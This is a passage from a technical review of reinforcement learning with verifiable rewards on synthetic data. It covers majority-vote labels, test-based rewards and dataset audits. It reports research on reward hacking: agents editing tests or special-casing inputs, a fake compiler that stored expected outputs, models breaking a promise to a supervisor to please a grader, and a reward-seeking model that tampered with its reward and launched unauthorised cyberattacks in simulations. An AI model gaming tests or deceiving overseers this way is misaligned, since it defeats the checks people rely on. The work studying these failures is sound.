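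However, a problem can be far from the original exercises and still be familiar to GPT-4o. Garg and colleagues also found no strong bias in which topics survived filtering, and the filtered sets were more varied by their measure of diversity. The losses were concentrated among problems with several interacting constraints or exact numerical answers, so difficulty may explain much of the apparent loss of novelty.

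Two other studies give only indirect support. *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026) found that filtering for correctness improved the quality of its test files but left a smaller and less diverse dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a model sometimes produced no usable tests even when it could see a correct solution. The researchers suggested that unusual input formats or unstated constraints might be the reason, but did not investigate.

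None of these studies trained a model on rejected unfamiliar problems that people had repaired. Until one does, the main argument for recovering such problems is coverage, and the time required is easier to estimate than the benefit. If a person needs 20 minutes to review a problem and one in five turns out to be sound, each recovered problem takes 100 minutes of expert time. It therefore makes sense to start with topics that the rest of the dataset barely covers.

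## Using the model's own agreement as the training reward

An agreement filter uses the majority label once, before training starts. A developer can instead take a new vote at every training step, so that the model's current answers determine the reward. Because this method needs only problem statements, it is tempting for synthetic problems that have no trusted answers. It has produced both large gains and complete collapses.

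### Majority labels in place of an answer key

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to unlabeled test questions and called it test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Training then uses 32 of the 64 answers, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label and 0 for each one that doesn't. Everything else works as in ordinary RLVR. When the same question comes up again, the program takes a new label from the updated model's answers, so the label can change.

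Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 contest, without the correct answers, raised its accuracy on those questions from 12.9% to 40.2%. When the model was trained separately on each of four benchmarks, its average score rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA score fell slightly. A single answer from the trained model was also more accurate than a majority vote among the untrained model's answers, so training did more than teach the model to always give its original most common answer.

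Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B probably often failed to finish or to give its answer in the expected form, so part of the gain probably comes from fixing these failures rather than from better mathematics. It initially solved only 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. Training on those problems raised this to 71% and cut the average length of its answers from 2,339 tokens (word pieces) to 624. The gain was 17 points on the hardest problems, compared with 45 on the easiest.

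Zuo and colleagues also looked at why training works when many labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the individual rewards were. Suppose 10 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 4 are correct and the other 50 are scattered. The wrong number becomes the label, so the 10 answers that match it are wrongly rewarded and the 4 correct ones wrongly get 0. The 50 scattered answers also get 0, as they should, so 78% of the rewards are right.

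That percentage is misleading, because all ten rewarded answers are wrong and all four correct ones get no reward. In the earlier formula, the false rejection rate is 1 and the false acceptance rate is 10/60, so *J*, the average advantage of being correct, is about −0.17. *J* can never be positive on a problem with a wrong majority label. Any improvement on such a problem has to come from training on other problems.

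### How a wrong majority grows

The correct answer to the earlier question about counting the whole numbers from 10 to 50 is 41. If 9 of 16 samples give 40, 5 give 41 and 2 give something else, the average reward for matching the majority answer is 9/16, or 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.50. After GRPO's normalisation, each answer of 40 has an advantage of +0.88, and each of the others, including the five correct ones, has an advantage of −1.13. At the next vote, 40 will probably have a larger share.

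If all 16 samples eventually give 40, they all earn the same reward, so the problem stops contributing to training. Switching to a true answer key at that point would not help, because all 16 samples would earn a reward of 0 and there would be no correct answer to reinforce.

Wrong majorities are most common on hard questions, where a developer most wants the model to improve. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, compared three mathematics benchmarks and found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, found a similar pattern within DAPO, a collection of contest problems. Majority labels there were much less accurate when few of the 64 samples supported them.

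Liao and colleagues added evidence from outside the vote. A second model turns each sample's reasoning into a short Python program, and the sample counts as verified if the program's output matches its answer. In their best setting, a verified sample gets five votes and an unverified one gets one. If three of the five answers of 41 pass this check and none of the nine answers of 40 do, 41 wins by 17 votes to 9. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 20.8%. The check was right only about 73% of the time, and giving verified answers extra votes worked better than discarding unverified ones.

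The difference was larger on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Training on plain majority labels lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the answers, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### Runs that collapsed

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, treating its most common answer to each problem as correct, and tested it on separate contest questions. After training on two of the sets, its best scores were about as good as with true answers. When it trained on DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

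During the collapse, the reward jumped towards its maximum, and the KL distance between the model and its starting point jumped too. The model was now writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this behaviour is optimal under a reward for agreement, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Learning to do this can also be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

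Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw the same result in another subject. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority labels. Its scores rose for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. On a question about how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, its working reached the correct 68.4 grams, and on one about the top speed of a wheel, its working contained the right formula. In both cases all the samples gave 0 as the final answer, so the reward was 1.

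In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra pretraining in mathematics, improved and stayed stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. After the researchers trained the Llama base model on more mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, training with majority labels improved its scores. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the model can do before this training starts.

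A run can also go wrong without a dramatic collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with majority labels and tracked the share of samples that agreed with each label. This share rose much faster than in a run trained on true answers and soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off around step 125. The final score was 22%, compared with 63% for the run trained on true answers. This gap overstates the difference in ability because both runs used the test questions for training, so the model trained on true answers could memorise them.

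The *RESTRAIN* experiments avoid that problem by testing on other benchmarks. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems raised its average score from 38.0 to 42.2 with majority labels and to 51.4 with true answers. Yu and colleagues then changed the reward so that it credited several answers in proportion to their support, penalized every sample when the majority was weak, and gave less weight to problems with little agreement. This version reached 51.0 without using any true answers.

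### When the model also writes the problems

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a single base model, a Challenger and a Solver, in turn. The Challenger writes problems and is rewarded when they are near the limit of what the Solver can do. The Solver then trains on those problems, using its own majority answers as labels. The paper reports that this raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning, with no outside problems or answers.

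This arrangement can make the labels less accurate, because the Solver's samples disagree on problems at the limit of its ability, and small majorities are less reliable. As the DiagEvo results showed, label accuracy can fall over several rounds of this kind of training.

Including some known correct answers may prevent this decline. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with some labeled problems and adds unlabeled ones over three rounds. It reports that label accuracy rose in each round, even as the selected problems became harder. The two systems use different models and problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labeled data.

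### Why errors on different problems can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training with majority labels so often works. Each training step adds up the gradients from all the problems in a batch. A problem's gradient is a set of small changes to the model's parameters that would make the rewarded answers more likely. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

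Let *G*_gold be the sum of the gradients with true answers and *G*_mv the sum with majority labels. The two differ only because of problems whose majority label is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into two parts:

*G*_mv = (1 − β) *G*_gold + *E*_⊥.

The shrinkage, β, is the fraction of the true-answer update that is missing from the majority-vote update. The misdirection, *E*_⊥, is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the true-answer update. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate, so only misdirection changes the direction in which the model moves.

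Misdirection depends on whether the errors on different problems point the same way. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong, all the gradients and errors have the same length, and the average cosine between two true-answer gradients is 0.02. If the average cosine between two errors is 0, the misdirection is 32% as long as the true-answer update in a batch of 100 problems, but only 4% in a batch of 10,000. If the average cosine between two errors is also 0.02, the figures are 40% and 30%, and the misdirection stays above 30% however large the batch is.

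For Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured cosine between true-answer gradients averaged 0.022 on problems with a correct majority and 0.007 on those with a wrong one. Between errors it was at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. Wilson and colleagues then estimated the cosine between the average majority-vote update and the average true-answer update for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correction for the limited number of problems, every estimate was between 0.99 and 1.02. (Sampling error can push the estimate above 1.)

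In the first training batch, the majority label was wrong for 76 of the 256 problems. The update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76 problems.

### Random flips and flips by a shared rule

The same paper derives what happens when a verifier makes purely random mistakes. Suppose it flips each reward independently with probability *e*, where *e* is less than one half. A reward *r*, which is 0 or 1, then becomes on average

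(1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *r*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*r*.

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant *e*, so the expected update is (1 − 2*e*)*G*_gold. The factor 1 − 2*e* is *J* with both error rates equal to *e*. If 30% of rewards are flipped, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its size. The result is exact when the rewards are not also divided by the group's standard deviation.

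Wilson and colleagues compared random reward flips with flips that follow one rule on every problem. Under that rule, the longest correct answers lost their reward and the shortest wrong ones received it. The table shows the estimated cosine between each resulting update and the true-answer update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Rewards flipped, approximately | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
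| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping 30% of the rewards at random left the update pointing in the true-answer direction, though that estimate is too noisy for a confidence interval. Flipping the same share by a shared rule turned the update slightly away from that direction. Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong on these samples, and its update had a cosine of 0.997 with the true-answer direction.

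The experiment in the first column flipped the reward of each answer separately, whereas a wrong answer key affects all the answers to a problem, so every correct one loses its reward. The column therefore doesn't show that 30% wrong answer keys would be acceptable in a dataset.

Rahman and colleagues replaced the true answers to some of their 2,048 training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Most models tolerated 30% wrong answers, and Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70%. Llama models got worse when 50% or more were wrong. These results fit the idea that mistakes specific to single problems do limited damage, but tolerance varies between models.

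### Similar updates, different final results

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with each kind of reward. With majority-vote training, improvement on one problem spread to others. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected from new samples alone.

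Training on true answers still gave better results than training on majority labels. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority labels raised it to 77.2%. Single-answer accuracy rose by similar amounts, 26 points with true answers and 24 with majority labels. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap in voting accuracy, so the gap must have a cause other than misdirection within each step.

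One possible cause is that small errors build up. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for true-answer gradients. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the useful signal.

The evidence is also narrow. All the models are small, all the problems are mathematical, and only one model went through full training runs, with two runs per reward. That model belongs to the Qwen family, whose members can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The runs were short, and the analysis stops at step 15, when the randomness of the model's outputs began to rise sharply.

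### Fitting the two sets of results together

The collapses and the cancelling errors are compatible if the errors change during training. At first, the model makes a different mistake on each problem, and the effects of these mistakes on training mostly cancel. But giving the same final answer to every problem earns a reward each time, so once the model starts doing this, its errors all push training in the same direction. The answer 0 to the questions about sucrose and the wheel is an extreme example of a shared error. This explanation is a conjecture, because no study has measured gradients through a full collapse.

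Wilson and colleagues' run may have ended before a collapse could begin. It used 256 problems per step, so its 20 steps covered 5,120 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, and their model peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, though the settings differ too much for a close comparison. DAPO has 17,398 problems, so their model began to collapse before it had seen any of them twice, which means repeated practice on the same wrong labels can't be the whole cause.

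The pattern of the errors therefore matters more than their rate. A model that makes unrelated slips on a third of its problems may still get useful updates, but one that forgets to add one on every counting problem may learn the mistake more firmly, even if those problems are a small part of the dataset. Synthetic problems could make this worse, because a generator that writes hundreds of variations on one exercise gives the solver hundreds of chances to make the same mistake. Wilson and colleagues did not test such datasets.

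No one yet has a reliable rule for predicting which case applies. A month after their paper, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) said that a formal account of when majority labels are reliable was still missing.

The studies also disagree about remedies. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from a frozen copy of the original model kept training stable and worked about as well as fresh votes. Fixed labels cannot drift towards a single answer. Wilson and colleagues found that such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the update that training on true answers would give. Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training on the easiest third of DAPO, and reached scores comparable to those from training on the whole set with true answers. In the *RESTRAIN* comparison, frozen labels averaged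 43.1 and easy problems 42.8, little better than the 42.2 for plain majority voting.

### Warning signs during a run

A model that gets better at a problem also gives the correct answer more consistently, so rising agreement alone is no cause for alarm. The gap between agreement and accuracy is the useful signal. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the difference between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 when the model trained on majority labels, but stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 when it trained on true answers.

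Measuring this gap requires held-out problems with trusted answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used them to stop training near peak accuracy. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at about the same step. The table lists this check and others, most of which don't need trusted answers.

| What to track | Warning sign | Needs true answers? |
|---|---|---|
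| Agreement and held-out accuracy | Agreement rises while accuracy stays flat or falls | Yes |
| Majority labels across a batch | Unrelated problems get the same label | No |
| KL distance from the starting model | A sudden jump, especially with a jump in reward | No |
| Final answers and the working above them | The working reaches one result and the final answer is another | No |
| Samples with a readable final answer | Their share keeps falling | No |
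| Wrong majority labels on held-out problems | Many come from the same mistake | Yes |

The second check takes one line of code and would have caught the model that answered 0 to everything. It needs a baseline from the start of the run, because small whole numbers are common answers to mathematics problems anyway.

If agreement keeps rising but held-out accuracy does not, the developer should go back to the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy, since further training on the same reward will probably widen the gap. If many of the wrong labels come from one mistake, a larger batch won't cancel it out. The developer should leave problems of that type out of the training set until it has answers to them from a source that does not make the mistake.

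## Reward hacking when tests decide the reward

In RLVR, a reward from a test suite doesn't depend on the model's own votes, so the model can't earn it just by agreeing with itself. But if the tests miss some errors, some wrong programs get the same reward as correct ones. Each reward makes the model more likely to write that program again. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

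### How training multiplies a rare false pass

Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly in 20% of its attempts. In another 1% it writes a wrong program that the tests accept (a false pass), and in the other 79% it fails. Correct programs and false passes both earn a reward of 1. In a simplified account, training multiplies the odds of every rewarded answer, relative to a failing one, by the same factor. This factor is e^(1/β) for the ideal solution to the RLVR objective with a KL penalty of weight β.

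Correct programs remain 20 times as common as false passes, however large the factor is. Once failures have almost disappeared, 95% of attempts are correct and 5% are false passes. If the model solves a harder problem only 0.1% of the time and the false-pass rate is still 1%, false passes are ten times as common as correct programs, and the model ends up with 9% of its attempts correct and 91% false passes.

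| Odds multiplied by | Easier problem: correct | Easier problem: false pass | Hard problem: correct | Hard problem: false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 69% | 3% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 100 | 92% | 5% | 5% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 8% | 83% |
| No limit | 95% | 5% | 9% | 91% |

On the hard problem, the average reward climbs from 0.011 to nearly 1, so a developer who watches only the reward will conclude that the model has learned to solve it. Weak tests do the most harm on hard problems because the outcome depends on how often wrong programs pass relative to how often the model writes correct ones. For training to end with 5% false passes on this problem, the tests could let through a wrong program only about once in 19,000 attempts.

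A high *J*, the acceptance rate for correct programs minus the rate for wrong ones, does not rule out reward hacking here. The tests accept every correct program and 1% of wrong ones, so *J* is 0.99. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that in an idealised version of GRPO, wrong answers die out whenever *J* is above 0. But its analysis treats the verifier's errors as random at each attempt, whereas a fixed test suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time.

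The same theory predicts a more extreme result than the table. Rad and colleagues find that common answers grow faster than rare ones, so the rewarded type of answer that was most common at the start eventually takes over. This can be a type of wrong program if the test suite always accepts it. On the hard problem, that type would reach 100% of attempts. It could do so even on the easier problem if the 20% of attempts that are correct were split among forty unrelated types of program, at 0.5% each.

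### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's most important omission is transfer between problems. It treats each problem as if the model trained on it alone, but practice on one problem changes how the model answers others. If training on easier problems raised the model's success rate on the hard one from 0.1% to 5%, while the false-pass rate stayed at 1%, the model would end at 83% correct instead of 9%.

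Transfer between problems can also spread a bad habit. As with majority labels, errors that follow one rule across many problems do more damage than unrelated ones. A trick that satisfies every verifier earns a reward on every problem, not just on one as a bug in a single sorting function would. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that also accepted wrong answers with a certain feature. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% when the feature was the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the feature was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a feature that earned the reward only half the time.

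The calculation also assumes unlimited samples. In GRPO with eight attempts per problem, only about 8% of groups for the hard problem contain a pass, and in nine out of ten of those groups, every pass is false. When all eight attempts fail, the group has no effect on training, so a short run may barely change the model's behavior on the hard problem. If the model never solves a problem, training has no correct attempt to reinforce.

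### Honest mistakes that weak tests accept

A false pass can come from an honest attempt with a bug that no test exposes, or from a program written to target the tests, such as one that stores their expected outputs. Researchers often call both reward hacking, but a bug in an honest attempt usually affects one problem, while the habit of targeting tests can carry over to others.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied honest mistakes by training two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems. The original tests set the reward for one version, and EvalPlus's much larger set of extra tests set it for the other. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps, and the extra tests scored both versions on held-out problems.

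Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on that difference. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share hardly changed during training. This fits the odds model, which predicts a constant share on each problem. The share did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either.

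The models already made most of the same mistakes before training. Zhang picked 11 problems with persistent false passes and sampled new programs from the original models. On nine of them, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of the accepted wrong programs as it did after training. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests or their inputs, or because of time limits.

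This is good evidence that weak tests can inflate the reward without much damage to ability, but it comes from small models and basic exercises. The evidence is weakest for hard problems. The untrained model failed every attempt at 17 of the 20 held-out problems with the weakest tests, so it had little ability to lose on them. On all held-out problems with some weakness in their tests, the score with the stronger tests was 1.6 points higher for the Qwen model but 1.4 points lower for a DeepSeek model.

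Better tests did improve scores in Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Themis* (2026). In this system, a language model writes one program that generates inputs and another that checks them against the problem's constraints, and existing correct solutions supply the outputs. With DeepSeek-R1 as the writer, the tests caught 95.6% of a collection of model-written wrong programs, compared with 89.3% for TACO's own tests. The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters on TACO problems. Replacing the original tests raised the average over three benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.8 points. (One printed average is too high for its own benchmark scores, and these figures use the recalculated value.)

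Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on KodCode. With 10,000 random problems, the reward quickly approached 1 and the average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. The researchers blame false passes, but easy problems, which are common in KodCode, could also contribute, because a group in which every attempt passes has no effect on training even if all the programs are correct. Dropping easy problems and those with few tests raised the score to 57.7, and then improving the tests for the remaining problems raised it to 58.8. The gain of about one point from this last step is the better measure of how much test quality matters.

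Comparisons between datasets show larger differences but are harder to interpret. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests, and on two synthetic datasets. They also tried replacing the tests with a reward model that scores programs without running them. The reward model was trained on programs that had passed or failed DeepCoder's tests. The table gives average scores on four coding benchmarks. Before this training, the models scored 25.0 (8B) and 31.8 (14B).

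| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, reward model | 14B, tests | 14B, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 37.0 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| KodCode | 33.5 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| rStar-Coder | 35.4 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

DeepCoder's advantage may come from its problems as well as its tests. Replacing the tests with a reward model helped DeepCoder, whose tests were already good, about as much as it helped the synthetic datasets, or more. If weak tests were the main reason the synthetic datasets scored lower, those datasets should have gained the most.

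### Gaps between visible and hidden tests

A program may pass the tests its author could see but fail hidden ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined the same features, as the written specification required. Coding agents repeatedly revised their programs against the visible tests, with no further training of the model.

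Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

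Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap", but they found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not use columns from joined tables. An agent could make this design error without trying to cheat.

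The clearest exploit was a "compiler" that stored the expected results of the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the fake one because its visible score was higher. Selection can therefore favour an exploit even when the model can also make legitimate progress.

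### Measuring deliberate targeting

To isolate deliberate targeting of the tests, researchers need tasks that no program can pass while following the specification. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks by changing tests to contradict the written specification. They told agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on software-repair tasks where one expected value had changed, and 2.9% of the time on contest problems with the same kind of change. The agents' methods included editing the tests and recognising particular test inputs.

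Wrong expected outputs in a verifiable dataset accidentally make some tasks impossible. Correct programs get no reward on these tasks. The only programs rewarded are those that share the test writer's mistake or target the test, meaning they are written to pass it rather than solve the problem. A model that rarely targets tests might therefore learn to do so from a few badly labeled problems, though *ImpossibleBench* did not test this, since it evaluated already trained models without training any on its tasks.

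In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how reward hacking grows in training. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also change the problem or the code that checked the answer. A hidden check recorded whether it had solved the original problem. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 example solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the visible check. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2% of these, which the filter could not remove because they passed the same check it relied on.

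Of eight models that went straight into RLVR, two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on the examples before running RLVR again. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%, and their ability to solve the real problem collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning. The researchers also report that the cheating carried over to ordinary coding benchmarks. There, they counted a program as cheating only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers, not if it merely failed a hidden test.

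A model can also learn to do whatever it believes the grader wants, without learning any particular exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Two copies of each version were fine-tuned on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, on a task they could complete only by breaking the promise.

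The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On questions of coding style, sensitivity to the grader also rose during training, although the evidence was mixed on some tasks, including realistic agent work. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training to exploit tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

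It is less certain how far reward hacking spreads beyond coding. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models trained in the company's real coding environments and on synthetic documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the wider misbehaviour they found as strong and consistent. In its own experiment, which used reinforcement learning alone, the exploits depended on context and spread little to other behaviour.

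In an Anthropic experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward to get a high score. It never carried out these attacks before the training. But the trained model behaved well in evaluations with no clear grader, so the usual tests of behaviour would probably miss the problem.

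### When the trained model's family also wrote the tests

None of these training experiments varied only the family that wrote the tests, so they don't show how much a shared family adds to reward hacking. Measurements do show that models from one family often fail together, and that a small model's false passes during training mostly come from mistakes it made before.

A shared model family plausibly makes both problems worse. Suppose nine in ten of a model's programs for the meetings problem treat meetings that touch as separate, but the problem's author meant them to count as overlapping. If a related model wrote the tests with the same misreading, the correct tenth gets no reward and training removes it. If the test writer had read the problem correctly, that tenth would get the reward instead, and the same training could raise the share of correct programs to nearly 100%. If the family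 makes the same mistake on many problems, transfer would strengthen the mistake further.

A related model might also find it easier to guess which inputs the test writer chose, even without seeing the tests. This is plausible but unproven, and there is some evidence against it. Ma and colleagues found that test suites built mainly from model-written data missed human errors more often than model errors.

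Zhang also tested whether models have more trouble recognising their own false passes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-Pro read programs without running them and rated how likely each was to be wrong. They scored 0.89 and 0.79 on false passes by the small Qwen model, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on their own false passes. However, they did about as badly on each other's, and the result for DeepSeek was too imprecise to show whether authorship mattered. The scores may have been lower because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

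Before any reinforcement learning, a builder can examine a particular pair of model families by running the model's programs on tests written by the related model, then checking the programs that pass against tests from another source. In Zhang's experiment, 16 samples per problem were enough to predict fairly well on which problems training would reward false passes (a rank correlation of 0.80).

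### Defences and their costs

**Hidden tests from another source.** In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests visible but read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though agents could still write code that special-cased the tested inputs. In RLVR, training can still reinforce honest mistakes that the hidden tests miss, so the builder also needs a separate test suite, never used for the reward, to track real ability.

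Using a trusted verifier for part of the training helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments with planted errors, using a correct verifier every ten steps meant that progress was delayed rather than permanently stalled. Preventing a collapse required one every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the rewarded feature. Repairing the worst test suites before training is usually better. In Zhang's experiment, repairing 18 of the 250 suites would have removed about half of the false passes, although some of those repairs would be to the extra tests.

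**Refreshed tests.** Programs that the model writes during training can reveal gaps in the tests that an earlier audit missed. Zhang found false passes this way on 74 problems where the first audit had found none, mostly because that audit had sampled too few passing programs. The builder can add tests for these gaps and continue training. The closest evidence that this works comes from language models used as judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, retraining a judge on known tricks cut the average number of false acceptances in a run from 655 to 42. A new search still found tricks that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

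Each new test needs the same checks as the original ones, and rewards from before and after a change to the tests can't be compared. One thorough repair of the tests may be enough for small models on simple exercises, where Zhang saw no increase in false passes.

Zhong and colleagues found that clear task wording greatly reduced cheating on contest problems. When the instructions told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On software repairs, similar wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, but a formal option to stop and ask for human help reduced it further, to 9%. That option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

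Newer evidence confirms that instructions are not enough. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), telling agents not to replace missing software packages with fakes made this less common, but some agents broke rules they had just quoted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same behaviour in other agents. Instructions have another weakness in RLVR: if a model earns 0 for reporting a faulty test and 1 for targeting it, training will discourage the report. The builder has to reward justified reports, or remove the problem until someone has checked it.

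**Review of sampled passes.** A reviewer can find exploits that the tests accept, but a small random sample may contain none. If 1.2% of passing programs cheat, as in *Countdown-Code*, a sample of 100 has a 30% chance of including none of them. A sample of about 250 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Automated monitors reduce how much the reviewer has to read, but they miss many cases. In *ImpossibleBench*, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems and 42% to 65% on software repairs.

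Honest mistakes take longer to judge, because the reviewer has to work out what the program should have done. Zhang revised the audit rules several times, and the share of suspected false passes that counted as wrong fell from 69% to 48% as more faults in the extra tests came to light. Reviewers should therefore start with passes on problems that the model rarely solved before training. On the hard problem in the odds example, ten out of eleven passes are false from the start, so reading two would reveal at least one false pass 99% of the time.

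## Auditing a finished dataset

An audit estimates how many items in a dataset are wrong and how many good items the filter threw away. Someone outside the project can do it if the builder kept the sampled answers, the test results and the rejected items. Without the rejected items, nobody can estimate how many good ones the filter threw away.

### Choosing what to check

The auditor starts by finding out which model wrote each problem statement, answer, test and expected output, and what that model could see at the time. The auditor can then tell which models are unrelated enough to serve as reviewers, and which items share a solution and tests, such as KodCode's rewritten questions and their originals. The auditor should sample originals and apply each verdict on a solution to its copies.

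The auditor then groups the kept items by level of agreement and draws a random sample from each group and from the rejects. The builder can compare the defect rates in these samples to see whether a stricter pass mark would help. Picking suspicious items instead would uncover more defects per hour, but the auditor couldn't use them to estimate how common defects are.

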